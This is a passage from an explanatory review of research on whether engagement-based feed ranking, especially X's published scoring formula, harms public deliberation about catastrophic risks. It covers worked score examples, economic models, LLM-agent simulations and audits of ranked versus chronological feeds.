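# Do Feed-Ranking Algorithms Weaken Society's Capacity to Deliberate about Catastrophic Risks?

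## How feeds are ranked and what deliberation about catastrophic risk requires

A feed-ranking algorithm decides which posts a social media platform shows each user, and in what order. The simplest alternative is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Twitter and Instagram worked that way until 2016. A ranked feed orders posts by a score that the algorithm calculates separately for each user. On most large platforms, the score depends mainly on predicted engagement, where engagement means recorded actions such as clicks, likes, replies, reposts and viewing time.

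Critics of engagement-based ranking argue that it places hostile and misleading political posts above others, leaving the public more divided, worse informed and less trusting of institutions. Some also worry that a divided public might respond badly to pandemics, climate change and advanced AI, which all require many people to notice a danger, believe roughly the right things about it and make sacrifices together. Skeptics answer that hostility between parties was growing in the United States long before ranked feeds existed, and that people seek out much of what they read. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of what the algorithm computes and a clear idea of which abilities a society would have to lose for the critics to be right.

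### From candidate posts to a feed

Outsiders know most about feed ranking on X, formerly Twitter, because the company released much of its ranking code in March 2023 and has released newer versions since January 2026. Its ranked feed, "For You", is the default for all users, according to Social Media Today. The documentation released with the code in May (X, 2026) describes what happens each time someone opens the feed.

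The system looks up whom the user follows and what the user has recently liked, replied to and shared. It then gathers candidate posts, some from a store of recent posts by followed accounts and others from a search across the rest of the platform. For that search, a model represents the user's history and each post as a list of numbers, then retrieves the posts whose lists most closely match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

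Next, a neural network adapted from Grok-1, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, predicts how likely the user is to take various actions on each remaining post. The May documentation lists fifteen, including liking, replying, reposting and following the author, as well as muting, blocking and reporting. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the products. It lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, and keeps the highest-scoring posts. A final filter removes deleted posts, spam and gore. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the larger code release of August 2026, reports that the system starts with a few thousand candidate posts, keeps 50 after scoring and shows the user 35.

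X's 2023 system was broadly similar. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe a quick model that narrowed a pool of roughly 1,500 candidate posts, about half of them from followed accounts, before a larger network made the predictions. X has since replaced that network but still combines the predictions in a weighted sum.

None of the fifteen predictions concerns whether a post is true or whether the user will be glad to have read it. The ranking uses engagement as a proxy for interest. Ziv Epstein, a researcher quoted in Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, says this is because engagement is easy to measure.

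### The score

The formula at the center of the system is short:

S = sum of (weight × predicted probability), over all the actions

In the 2023 code, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. For example, two posts might compete for a place in one person's feed. For post A, the model predicts a like with probability 0.10, a repost with probability 0.02 and a reply with probability 0.01. For post B, the probabilities are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.03.

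- Post A: (0.5 × 0.10) + (1.0 × 0.02) + (13.5 × 0.01) = 0.205
- Post B: (0.5 × 0.04) + (1.0 × 0.01) + (13.5 × 0.03) = 0.435

Post B ranks higher because of the predicted replies, even though the user is two and a half times as likely to like post A. Post B's score would be the same whether those replies were thanks or insults.

Li and Gao note that in August 2026 X published weights that cut the reply weight to 5.0. With the other two weights held fixed, post B still scores higher, at 0.18 to 0.12. The order would flip only if the reply weight fell below 2. Among thousands of candidates, however, many pairs have closer scores than these two, and a cut of that size would reorder them.

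Because the formula is a sum, any action can make up for any other at a fixed rate. Under the 2023 weights, one percentage point of reply probability counted for as much as 27 points of like probability; with the reply weight at 5.0, it counts for as much as 10. Li and Gao partly attribute the reach of misinformation to this interchangeability. Bridging-based ranking instead favors posts approved of by people who usually disagree.

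Some weights are negative. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out that the 2023 formula already gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, such as a tap on "not interested in this tweet". In the August 2026 code, the weight for a report is −234. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply the probability that this particular viewer will act, not the number of reports or likes a post has already received, so some users were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large for such a small probability to affect the score.

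Several of the newer rules can outweigh a change in the basic weights. The table applies them one at a time to post B, with the reply weight at 5.0 and the like and repost weights at their 2023 values. Post A, an original post from an account the user follows, stays at 0.12.

| Circumstance of post B | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same as post A | weighted sum only | 0.18 |
| Author is someone the user does not follow | sum × 0.75 | 0.135 |
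| Original post; author and user follow each other | reply weight rises to 20 | 0.63 |
| Viewer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of reporting it | subtract 234 × 0.001 | −0.054 |
| Carries a label for soliciting replies | reply term drops out | 0.03 |

The multiplier, the mutual-follow bonus and the report weight come from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. The label is newer. In the December 2026 thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads each code release with an AI model, found the label and X's description of it but could not confirm that the last switch in the ranking was on.

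The same thread shows that the weights change quickly. The weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December, in four steps, and the weight on a like was 0.708 by then. In October, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading. An experiment from 2020 or 2023 tested a formula that is no longer in use, so its result applies today only to the extent that the old and new systems are similar.

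Published code also has limits as evidence. Researchers told Engadget, in *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), that the January release was not transparent in a way they could use. The August release partly addressed that complaint by including the weights and making the public codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Outsiders still cannot check that the live site runs the same code with the same settings. And as Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* argues, a preference for some kind of content may now sit inside the trained network, where reading the code would not reveal it. To learn what people see, researchers need audits, studies that record an algorithm's output using real users or automated test accounts.

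Other large platforms also predict reactions and combine the predictions, but they use different content and signals. Facebook was built around friends, groups and pages, and in 2018 it gave more weight to comments and other exchanges between people, which it called "meaningful social interactions". TikTok mostly shows videos from accounts the user does not follow and plays them one at a time, so its system can infer a lot from viewing time, even about people who never tap anything. YouTube recommends videos on its home page and beside the one that is playing. It has long ranked them by expected watch time, and it also uses viewer satisfaction surveys. A finding about replies on X may therefore not apply to YouTube, where most viewers do not comment.

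### What deliberation about catastrophic risk requires

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being worldwide. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which parts of the world could best withstand such events, covers nuclear war, pandemics, large cyberattacks, volcanic eruptions, near-Earth objects such as asteroids, and geomagnetic storms, which can disable power grids. Many researchers add severe climate change and advanced AI. Public opinion matters much more for some of these risks than for others. A few space agencies could try to deflect an asteroid with little outside help, but a pandemic response fails if enough people refuse to cooperate.

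Deliberative capacity is a society's ability to notice a risk, form accurate beliefs about it, weigh options and act together on them. No survey or experiment measures all of these at once, but researchers can study them separately.

Attention is the most basic requirement, because people don't prepare for a danger they haven't noticed. Researchers can measure it by calculating a risk's share of posts and news stories, or by asking people to name the most important problems facing the country. People also need accurate beliefs. In early 2020, someone could think about Covid-19 all day and still be wrong about how it spread. Quizzes and true-or-false ratings of headlines measure accuracy fairly directly.

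Trust is harder to interpret because it helps a society only when the trusted institutions are competent. Trust in an agency that gives bad advice makes matters worse. Most surveys measure only how much people trust an agency, and a fall in trust counts as damage only if the agency deserved more. The clearest way to measure willingness to cooperate across parties is to have people judge the same policy under different party labels, but researchers more often use how the two sides feel about each other as a rough substitute.

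The last requirement is timely decisions. Experimenters can measure attention, beliefs, trust and willingness to cooperate in individuals, but a government's speed can be measured only for a whole country. Evidence on it has to come from history and comparisons between countries, which are much weaker evidence of cause and effect than experiments.

How much each part matters depends on how far the danger has progressed. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg, 2020) distinguishes three layers of defence: preventing a catastrophe from starting, responding before it reaches global scale, and surviving it if it does.

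Prevention depends heavily on attention and accurate beliefs, because people must take a harm seriously before it happens, based on arguments and forecasts. It also needs cooperation across parties. Arms control, emissions cuts and rules for dangerous research require sacrifices now for benefits that may come decades later, and they prevent little if the next government repeals them. Responding to a catastrophe depends more on trust and speed. In an epidemic, officials ask millions of people to change their behavior within days on incomplete evidence, and few people can check the advice themselves.

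Survival depends more on physical circumstances. The factors that appear most often in *No Place to Hide?* include geographic isolation, self-sufficiency in food, decentralization and high governance quality, meaning more democracy and less inequality. The study also calls for investment in preparation and for international agreements, which people have to decide on in calmer times. If ranked feeds affect survival, they probably do so years before a catastrophe, by contributing to decisions such as a legislature's failure to fund food reserves.

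*Extinction of the human species* finds that human extinction from natural threats is extremely unlikely and that the risk from human-made threats is far more uncertain. It argues that a civilization that handles lesser catastrophes well would be better placed to face anything worse, because it would keep its resources and its ability to coordinate. On that view, even a modest loss of deliberative capacity could matter for the gravest risks. Whether feed ranking causes such a loss, and how large it is, are empirical questions.

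### The chain from ranking to outcome

For ranking to make a catastrophe worse, a series of causes has to connect:

ranking → exposure → individual attitudes → collective decisions → outcome

During an epidemic, a feed-ranking algorithm might predict that posts attacking a vaccine will get many replies and place them higher (ranking). Users then see more of these posts than they would in a chronological feed (exposure), and some come to distrust the vaccine or the agency recommending it (attitudes). Fewer people get vaccinated, or a legislature drops a vaccine requirement (decisions), and more people die (outcome). Any of these steps may not lead to the next. Users may scroll past the posts, or the posts may mostly reach people who had already made up their minds. Officials may ignore online anger, and the disease may turn out mild enough that lower vaccination causes few additional deaths.

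Effects also tend to shrink along a causal chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ranking raises exposure to hostile political posts by 0.3 units and that each extra unit of exposure raises hostility by 0.2 units. Ranking then raises hostility by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 units, and the effect of that hostility on a legislature would still have to be estimated. This calculation assumes no feedback. If politicians and journalists learn which posts do well and write more of them, the total effect could be larger, and an experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people would miss the increase.

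What a study compares determines which cause it can identify. An experiment that gives some users of a platform a ranked feed and others a chronological one isolates the effect of ranking. Experiments in which people quit a platform measure the effect of social media as a whole, because people who quit lose the ranking along with friends' posts, notifications and perhaps an hour of screen time a day. Trends in national opinion also reflect other influences, including cable television, party leaders and the economy. A country can therefore grow more polarized as ranked feeds spread even if ranking contributed nothing, and a small effect of ranking does not rule out a larger effect of social media as a whole.

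### Units for attitudes and effects

Much of the evidence on attitudes concerns affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other. It differs from disagreement over policy, since two neighbors who want nearly the same tax rate can still be highly polarized in this sense if they despise each other's parties.

Researchers usually measure feelings toward political parties with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A voter who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55 points. If the same voter rates the other party 28 after some weeks with a different feed, the gap has narrowed by 3 points.

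Studies often convert such changes into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers are spread. Suppose the gap averages 55 points with an SD of 25. If answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall between 30 and 80. A drop of 3 points is then 3 ÷ 25 = 0.12 SD, which would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 45th. Converting to SDs lets readers compare a thermometer result with one from a five-point trust scale or a news quiz.

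Standard deviations can mislead, though, because they depend on how varied the sample is. In a more uniform sample with an SD of 15, the same 3-point shift would be 0.20 SD, so the effect would look two-thirds larger even though nobody's feelings had changed any more. The average also hides who moved. Everyone could have shifted slightly, or one person in ten could have shifted by 30 points while the rest stayed put. This difference matters because an angry tenth of the electorate can hold up a decision even when slightly cooler feelings across the whole electorate would not.

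## Theory and simulation: how ranking could weaken collective judgment

According to some theories of harm, society's shared judgment has become fragile. Others start from the algorithm and predict which posts it would favor. The theories about society are broader but less relevant to ranking itself.

### Arguments about a fragile society

Bak-Coleman, Alfano and colleagues (2021), in *Stewardship of global collective behavior*, reason roughly as follows:

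1. The way a group behaves depends on how its members produce and share information.
2. Natural selection first shaped those flows of information. Communication technology increasingly shapes them now.
3. Today's networks are larger and carry detailed information across the world at little cost, and researchers poorly understand the consequences.
4. That ignorance hinders democracy and action on global crises.

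*Stewardship of Global Collective Behavior* (2021) concludes that the study of collective behavior should become a "crisis discipline" like medicine, conservation and climate science, in which researchers have to advise on a complex system before they fully understand it. In the University of Washington's *Communication technology study of collective behavior must be crisis discipline* (2021), Bak-Coleman complained that people had adopted technology that alters behavior worldwide "without a theory of what will happen".

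The premises support the conclusion well, since ignorance about something important is a good reason to study it, but they don't establish whether the new networks have made collective judgment worse. Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom (2021) come closer to an answer in *Reply to Cheong and Jones*. They argue that companies built these systems to keep people engaged, a purpose "orthogonal" to information quality, and that nobody should expect a system organized around selling advertisements to promote global health. But a purpose unrelated to quality is no reason to expect decline either, and advertising also paid for most newspapers. The argument still needs evidence that the most engaging posts are worse than the ones people would otherwise read.

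The argument also covers much more than ranking, since a platform with chronological feeds would still connect millions of people cheaply and instantly. Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom oppose hasty restructuring of social networks, because sudden shocks to complex systems can set off cascading failures.

Seger (2023) argues in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk) that the level of epistemic security a society needs to handle its crises is rising. Epistemic security is the resilience of a society's ways of producing and sharing reliable information. Seger's conclusion does not depend on the present level being especially bad, or on the threats to it getting much worse.

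Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's epistemic security stays at 60 on a 100-point scale while the level it needs rises from 50 to 65. The country was safe and now falls short, although its information has not deteriorated. This calculation does not involve ranking. Measuring ranking's effect would require knowing the country's level with chronological feeds, and the argument is equally compatible with 57, 60 or 63.

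A rising threshold does affect how much a given harm matters. If the level would be 63 without ranking, the 3 points lost to ranking make no difference while the country needs 50, and all the difference when it needs 62. The same reasoning would apply to a benefit, if ranking helped people find good information. Seger allows for both sides. In a 2022 article, Seger, in *Exploring epistemic security*, wrote that good information is easier than ever to make accessible, and listed recommendation systems among several threats, alongside bots and deepfakes. The worry about recommendation systems was that they can aim propaganda at the people most likely to be swayed. An earlier report that Seger worked on, described in CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, adds that they make it harder to judge whether a source is trustworthy. (CSER is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in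 Cambridge.)

### What expert scenarios can show

The most recent attempt to make these worries concrete is *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026), a January report by the British think tank Demos with CETaS, a security research center at the Alan Turing Institute. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes the exercise behind it. In September 2025, 30 experts from industry, academia and government developed four imaginary crises. They mapped how citizens, governments, platforms and attackers would interact in each, then looked for places to intervene.

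In one crisis, the British financial system collapsed. In another, a far-right group carried out a chemical attack and deepfakes made a minority appear responsible. In the third, the courts broke down after AI corrupted digital records, and in the fourth, a foreign technology power used its control of digital infrastructure to cripple essential services.

In the financial crisis scenario, hostile states first wear down confidence in the banks with exaggerated but plausible stories. Small, real thefts from accounts then come to light and look like evidence of a cover-up. Panic spreads through social media, messaging apps and faked videos of trusted financial figures, and banking systems buckle under the withdrawals. Finally, one bank needs emergency support, which seems to confirm the rumors.

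This kind of mapping can reveal how one failure would lead to another and which agency has no plan for it, but not how likely the sequence is. Even if each of the five steps had a 50% chance of happening once the previous steps had occurred, the whole sequence would have a probability of only about 3%, though a detailed story tends to make it feel more likely.

Seger reports that similar exercises anticipated communication failures during Covid-19 and events resembling the 2024 Southport riots in England. According to *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (2026), published in the newsletter distillations/constellations, one of the team's 2018 scenarios was a pandemic with widespread disinformation about its origin. That was a good choice, although epidemiologists had been warning of a pandemic for decades. Judging the method's accuracy would also require counting the scenarios that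 never came true.

The exercise provides even less evidence about ranking. Seger's real precedent for the bank run, a 2019 rumor about Metro Bank, spread on WhatsApp, which shows messages in the order people send them. Everyday feed ranking is also not among the exercise's seven priorities: local news, media literacy, proof of where content comes from, cybersecurity, AI risk management, crisis protocols for platforms, and government preparedness.

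### Why a platform might build a filter bubble

Economic models make the link to ranking explicit. In *A Model of Online Misinformation*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2024) ask what a platform would do if its only goal were engagement and all its users reasoned perfectly.

In the model, each user starts with a political leaning. Users who receive an article can see whether its message is left-wing or right-wing and how reliable it looks, but not whether it is true. They can share it, ignore it or "dislike" it, which means calling it out in public. They want to share true articles and avoid sharing false ones. They also gain when others pass on what they shared, and lose when others dislike it. The platform decides who sees whose shares and tries to maximize the number of people who share.

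In one of the paper's examples, half the users think there is a 3/4 chance that the right-wing answer to some question is correct, and the other half put the chance at 1/4. A right-wing article arrives that looks unreliable, with only a 1/3 chance of being truthful. Truthful articles always support the correct answer, while false ones are no better than a coin toss. Bayes's rule then gives each user's belief that the article is truthful:

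belief = (prior × 1/3) ÷ (prior × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3)

The resulting probability that the article is true is 43% for right-leaning users and 20% for left-leaning users. A user gains 1 unit by sharing a true article and loses 1 unit by sharing a false one, so even a right-leaning user expects to lose by sharing (0.43 − 0.57 = −0.14).

Other people's reactions can reverse that result. If the platform shows the article only to right-leaning users and they all share it, approval adds 0.25 to each user's payoff, raising it to about +0.11. If the platform connects everyone, disapproval from the left-leaning half cancels out the approval, so the payoff stays at −0.14 and nobody shares. A platform that wants shares will therefore keep the article away from people who would object to it.

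Acemoglu and colleagues call the restraining influence of critics the "discipline effect". A "circulation effect" works against it, because an article confined to one camp reaches fewer people. For reliable articles, circulation matters more, and the platform does best by connecting everyone. For articles below a certain level of reliability, it does best by splitting users into two separate groups, a filter bubble. That cutoff rises as society becomes more polarized or the content more divisive, so existing polarization leads the platform to put more articles into bubbles.

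In the model, removing false articles can also increase users' exposure to them. Suppose a regulator removes 40% of false articles. Users correctly infer that any article still on the platform is more likely to be true, so those who would have objected to it become willing to share it, and the platform lets it spread to everyone. The average user then sees 60% of the original false articles, up from 50% when each one reached only half the users.

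All of this depends on how the platform treats disapproval. In the model, a dislike stops an article from spreading. On X, angry replies also raise a post's score, so the platform can gain by showing a post to people it will anger, as long as they don't block or report the author. Maximizing engagement could therefore either separate opposing camps or keep them quarrelling, depending on which reactions the formula rewards. The model also leaves out outrage and people's tendency to believe what they want to believe. Acemoglu and colleagues chose perfectly rational users as a starting point, and their result shows that filter bubbles can form even when users aren't gullible.

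### Quick reactions and thoughtful ones

Li and Gao start from X's published ranking formula. They count likes and reposts as fast reactions, which take one click, and replies and quote posts as slow ones, which require reading and writing. They argue that because the formula adds these reactions into one score, fast reactions can make up for a lack of slow ones, and that this helps low-credibility sources (publishers that independent raters judge to often publish false or misleading material).

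Li and Gao used 40 million posts about the 2024 US election. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up a smaller share of the replies, reposts and quotes on posts linking to low-credibility sources (33%) than on posts linking to mainstream news (46%). They then rebuilt a simplified version of X's 2023 ranking system, fed it 2,500 posts of each kind and simulated their spread 100 times under each scoring rule.

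As a remedy, Li and Gao propose multiplying a post's usual score by a number between 0 and 1, which falls below one half when the post's predicted replies and quotes, weighted as in the score, are below a threshold. Likes and reposts then count fully only for posts also predicted to draw written responses. In the simulation, this cut low-credibility posts' share of exposure by up to about 8% in relative terms, so a share of 20% could fall to 18.4%. The top tenth of the ranking stayed the same, and Li and Gao found no loss of engagement.

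Changing the weights worked much worse. Of 2,083 sets of weights, 74% widened the gap in favor of low-credibility posts. The weights that X published in August 2026 made no measurable difference.

These results support a narrower claim than the theory. Li and Gao compare one ranking formula with a stricter one, so they do not show that a ranked feed contains more low-credibility content than a chronological one. Even if the formula favors posts from low-credibility sources, those posts received only about a fifth of the actual views in the labeled sample and reach far fewer people than mainstream news does.

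The label "thoughtful" is also questionable. An insult typed in five seconds counts as a slow response, so a post that provokes hundreds of insults would easily pass the threshold. The threshold also doesn't detect falsehood. When Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 posts, the threshold demoted the misleading posts slightly less than the others. The same was true of posts that X users had flagged with fact-checking notes. The remedy slightly changes which publishers people see, but it has little effect on which claims they see.

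A third mechanism is that ranking by engagement gives more weight to people who react more often. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, had people click on an article in a ranked list and then optionally highlight it. A click alone adds 1 point to the article's popularity, while a click followed by a highlight adds 101 under the largest engagement reward. People with extreme views highlight more often, so their favorite articles climb the list. In the personalized version, moderate and extreme users on the same side share a list, so moderates see those articles at the top and click on them more.

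D'Ignazi and colleagues tested this loop with hundreds of participants and with simulated users. Compared with a neutral list, the version with strong personalization and a large reward for highlighting led people to choose more extreme articles and widened the gap between what people on the left and right read. The experiment changed both features at once, so only the simulations can separate their effects. It also measured only clicks, so it doesn't show whether people's beliefs changed.

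### Simulated users and chronological feeds

Much of the trouble might remain even if platforms stopped ranking posts by engagement. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) tested this on a small simulated platform. Its 500 users were copies of a language model, GPT-4o-mini, each with a profile based on a respondent to a US election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, a user could write a post about a news item, repost something or follow someone. Users saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five from accounts they didn't.

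The users soon sorted themselves by party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with an index that runs from −1 (all follows stay within a party) to +1 (all follows cross party lines). The average was −0.84, so about 92% of follows stayed within a party. Attention was also very unequal, and a tenth of users held at least three-quarters of all followers. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

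Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. Their basic platform is weak evidence for that, because it chose the five posts from strangers by engagement. The version that showed strangers' posts newest first is a better test. Attention became much more equal, and the most popular user had an average of 56 followers instead of 203. However, users' sorting by party did not decline, and the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more in an unfiltered feed.

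A version that favored posts showing empathy and reasoning weakened the link between partisanship and influence, and lowered the share of follows that stayed within a party from 92% to about 87%. But it also concentrated attention on a narrow set of high-scoring posts.

Even in the chronological version, half of the posts came from strangers, unlike in a real chronological feed. More seriously, language models may not behave like people. A model told that it is a Republican from Ohio may follow other Republicans more consistently than a real Republican would, because it has learned the stereotype. Larooij and Törnberg got the same broad results with two other language models, but those models may have the same bias.

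Comparing simulations with human behavior is a better check, but it is still rare. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) simulated 13,835 users and tested ways of getting people to engage with verified news. Moving news posts up the feed worked best. Adding news posts had an effect in the same direction as in a comparable study of humans, which is encouraging, but the comparison did not cover the change in ranking.

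Simulations like these are useful for finding unexpected side effects, such as the greater influence of extreme users in a chronological feed. They are a poor guide to the size of any effect on real people.

### The case that demand matters more

Skeptics think the main cause is the users themselves. In *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation* (Nature, 2024), Ceren Budak and colleagues argued that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that most of it goes to a narrow fringe with strong motives to seek it out. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday* that most attempts at mass persuasion fail because people compare new claims with what they already believe and consider who is making them.

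Together these points offer another explanation for the patterns that alarm critics. People who distrust vaccines look for anti-vaccine posts, and the algorithm shows them more in response. But they would have found such posts anyway through search, friends or the accounts they follow, so their reading reflects their distrust and does little to cause it.

D'Ignazi and colleagues cite a study of Facebook in which people's own choices reduced their exposure to opposing views more than ranking did. *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences*, a 2025 modeling paper, argues that like-minded groups can form even without filtering algorithms and when users have no preference for people like themselves.

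Alberto Acerbi, Sacha Altay and Mercier concluded in 2022 that raising trust in reliable news would do more good than fighting misinformation. Suppose that 5 of every 100 news items a person sees are false and that the person believes 30% of those. Eliminating every false item would prevent 1.5 false beliefs. Getting the person to accept another 2% of the 95 reliable items would add 1.9 true beliefs.

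But demand and ranking can work together. The loop that D'Ignazi and colleagues describe starts with people's own preferences, and the ranking then spreads the most active users' tastes to everyone else on their side. The Facebook study they cite also found that an item's position in the list strongly affected whether people clicked on it. So even a genuine preference can have less effect under a different ranking.

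Resistance to persuasion also protects people less from hostility than from falsehood. A true story about something outrageous the other party did can make readers angrier without changing any factual belief. People who are hard to persuade of a lie may be just as hard to persuade of a real but unfamiliar danger. If Mercier is right, a society could respond badly to a new risk even if its feeds ranked content perfectly.

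### Predictions that studies can check

The two theories overlap, but they lead to different expectations in several kinds of study.

| Study | If ranking is the main cause | If demand is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Compare ranked and chronological feeds for the same users | Ranked feeds contain clearly more hostile or low-credibility posts | The feeds differ little, because users chose the accounts behind such posts |
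| Record who sees low-credibility sources | Many people who never looked for them | A small group that also seeks them out elsewhere |
| Switch people to a chronological feed for some weeks | Exposure falls, then hostility and false beliefs | Exposure may change, but attitudes barely move |
| Keep the ranking but change its rule | Attitudes improve when the rule demotes hostile posts | People find similar posts by other routes |

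Some of the models make more specific predictions. If Acemoglu and colleagues are right, unreliable articles, but not reliable ones, should reach a politically narrower audience in a ranked feed than in a chronological one. Larooij and Törnberg's simulation implies that chronological feeds would spread attention more evenly but leave people following their own side.

Changing the feed could also alter what people see without altering what they think. The critics would then be right about how the algorithm affects exposure, but that exposure would not have shaped attitudes as they claim, at least over the length of the study.

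Experiments that switch individuals to a new feed for several weeks are a good test of whether ranking quickly changes readers' attitudes, but a poor test of Larooij and Törnberg's mechanism, in which reposts gradually determine who becomes widely followed.

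## Audits of what ranked feeds show people

Audits can test whether ranked feeds really contain more hostile or misleading posts than chronological feeds do for the same people.

In some audits, researchers recruit real users, who install a browser extension that copies the posts in their ranked feed. The researchers then compare those posts with the ones a chronological feed would have shown the same person at the same moment. This holds constant whom the person follows. However, volunteers are expensive and may not be typical users, and researchers can't control what they click on.

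Other audits use automated test accounts, known as sock puppets. Researchers decide everything these accounts do, so they can run hundreds that differ only in political leaning or stated age. The drawback is that a script that watches every video to the end doesn't behave much like a person.

### How researchers calculate amplification

Amplification compares how common a kind of post is in the two feeds:

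amplification = (share of ranked feed ÷ share of chronological feed − 1) × 100%

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) found that toxic posts made up 3.9% of the chronological feed on X and about 5.43% of the ranked one. That is a relative increase of about 39%, but a small change in what people see, about 15 more toxic posts per 1,000. Polarizing posts increased by less, 32%, but they already made up 14.0% of the chronological feed, so ranking added about 45 of them per 1,000.

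Morosini and colleagues point out that on X, the ratio combines the effect of reordering posts with the effect of adding posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, avoided this problem by counting only posts from followed accounts. If 10% of all those posts reach a user's screen, but 15% of the posts from one group of accounts do, that group's amplification is 50%.

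A chronological feed is not a neutral baseline either. It favors accounts that post often, and past recommendations have influenced whom people follow.

### Twitter's own control group

The largest audit came from inside Twitter. When the company introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on a chronological feed. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) compared this group with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. They counted how many people in each group saw at least one post by a given party's legislators between April and August 2020.

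Ranking increased the reach of all the major parties in the seven countries studied. In six of them, it amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where it amplified the Liberals by 43% and the Conservatives by 167%. In Germany, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Yet individual politicians on the right gained no more than those on the left. Both results can hold because politicians' audiences can overlap. Suppose two parties each have two politicians. Without ranking, each politician reaches 10 people and no audiences overlap, so each party reaches 20. Ranking then doubles each politician's audience to 20. If one party's politicians still reach different people, the party's total reach grows to 40, an amplification of 100%. If the other party's politicians both reach the same 20 people, its total reach stays at 20,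 an amplification of zero.

Huszár and colleagues found that far-left and far-right parties generally gained less from ranking than moderate parties in the same country. Among US news outlets, partisan sources gained more than centrist ones under one set of media ratings, but the pattern was less clear under another.

These figures probably understate the effect, because people in the control group still saw posts that users with ranked feeds had found and shared. They also come from a system that Twitter used under a previous owner and has since replaced.

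### Angry posts and the people who receive them

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied the feeds of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. It compared the first ten posts in each person's ranked feed with the ten newest posts from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all of the posts in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

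Ranked posts expressed more anger than chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD) overall and 0.75 SD among political posts. Ranked posts were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 SD each. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (0.08 SD). These standard deviations are of ratings in the chronological feed, so the figures are not comparable with changes in general attitudes toward the parties.

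Milli and colleagues also asked participants, for each post, whether they wanted to see more like it. Overall, participants rated posts in the ranked feed slightly higher than those in the chronological feed (0.06 SD), but they rated its political posts lower (0.18 SD). The result for political posts counts against the theory that algorithms simply meet demand. However, people may understate how much they like conflict in surveys, and Twitter's internal tests found that ranking made people spend more time on the site.

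Ranking feeds by what people say they want would not necessarily make the feeds less one-sided. When Milli and colleagues reordered each person's roughly 20 posts this way, the top ten became less angry and less partisan, mostly because fewer posts came from the other side and fewer attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) used the same data to examine which accounts gained from ranking. They matched right-leaning participants with similar left-leaning ones, leaving 376 people. Musk's account appeared in the ranked feeds of 179 participants and the chronological feeds of 94. Six news organizations, including the Associated Press and the BBC, were among the ten accounts that reached the most people in chronological feeds. None of the six were in the top ten in ranked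 feeds, where several partisan commentators replaced them. This could matter in an emergency, when people need to hear from established news organizations quickly. However, chronological feeds favor outlets that post all day.

Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility than left-leaning ones, whatever the participant's own politics. The advantage disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues accounted for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Musk had replied to it or reposted it. This suggests that the algorithm rewarded agitating posts and attention from Musk more than conservative views themselves. But the result is a correlation, and the three factors may share causes.

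These data also fit Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, in which a chronological feed spread attention more evenly without reducing political sorting. Participants saw about 22,900 different accounts in their chronological feeds and 11,800 in their ranked ones. The chronological feeds were also more divided by party. The ranked feeds showed the two sides more of the same accounts, which does not look like a filter bubble, but many of those accounts were provocative.

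Morosini and colleagues checked whether the pattern held on X after the 2024 US election. They ran 1,120 accounts controlled by GPT-4o, a language model that played 14 personas based on census data and a survey of political types. For 24 days in November, the model browsed both feeds from each account and chose whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on.
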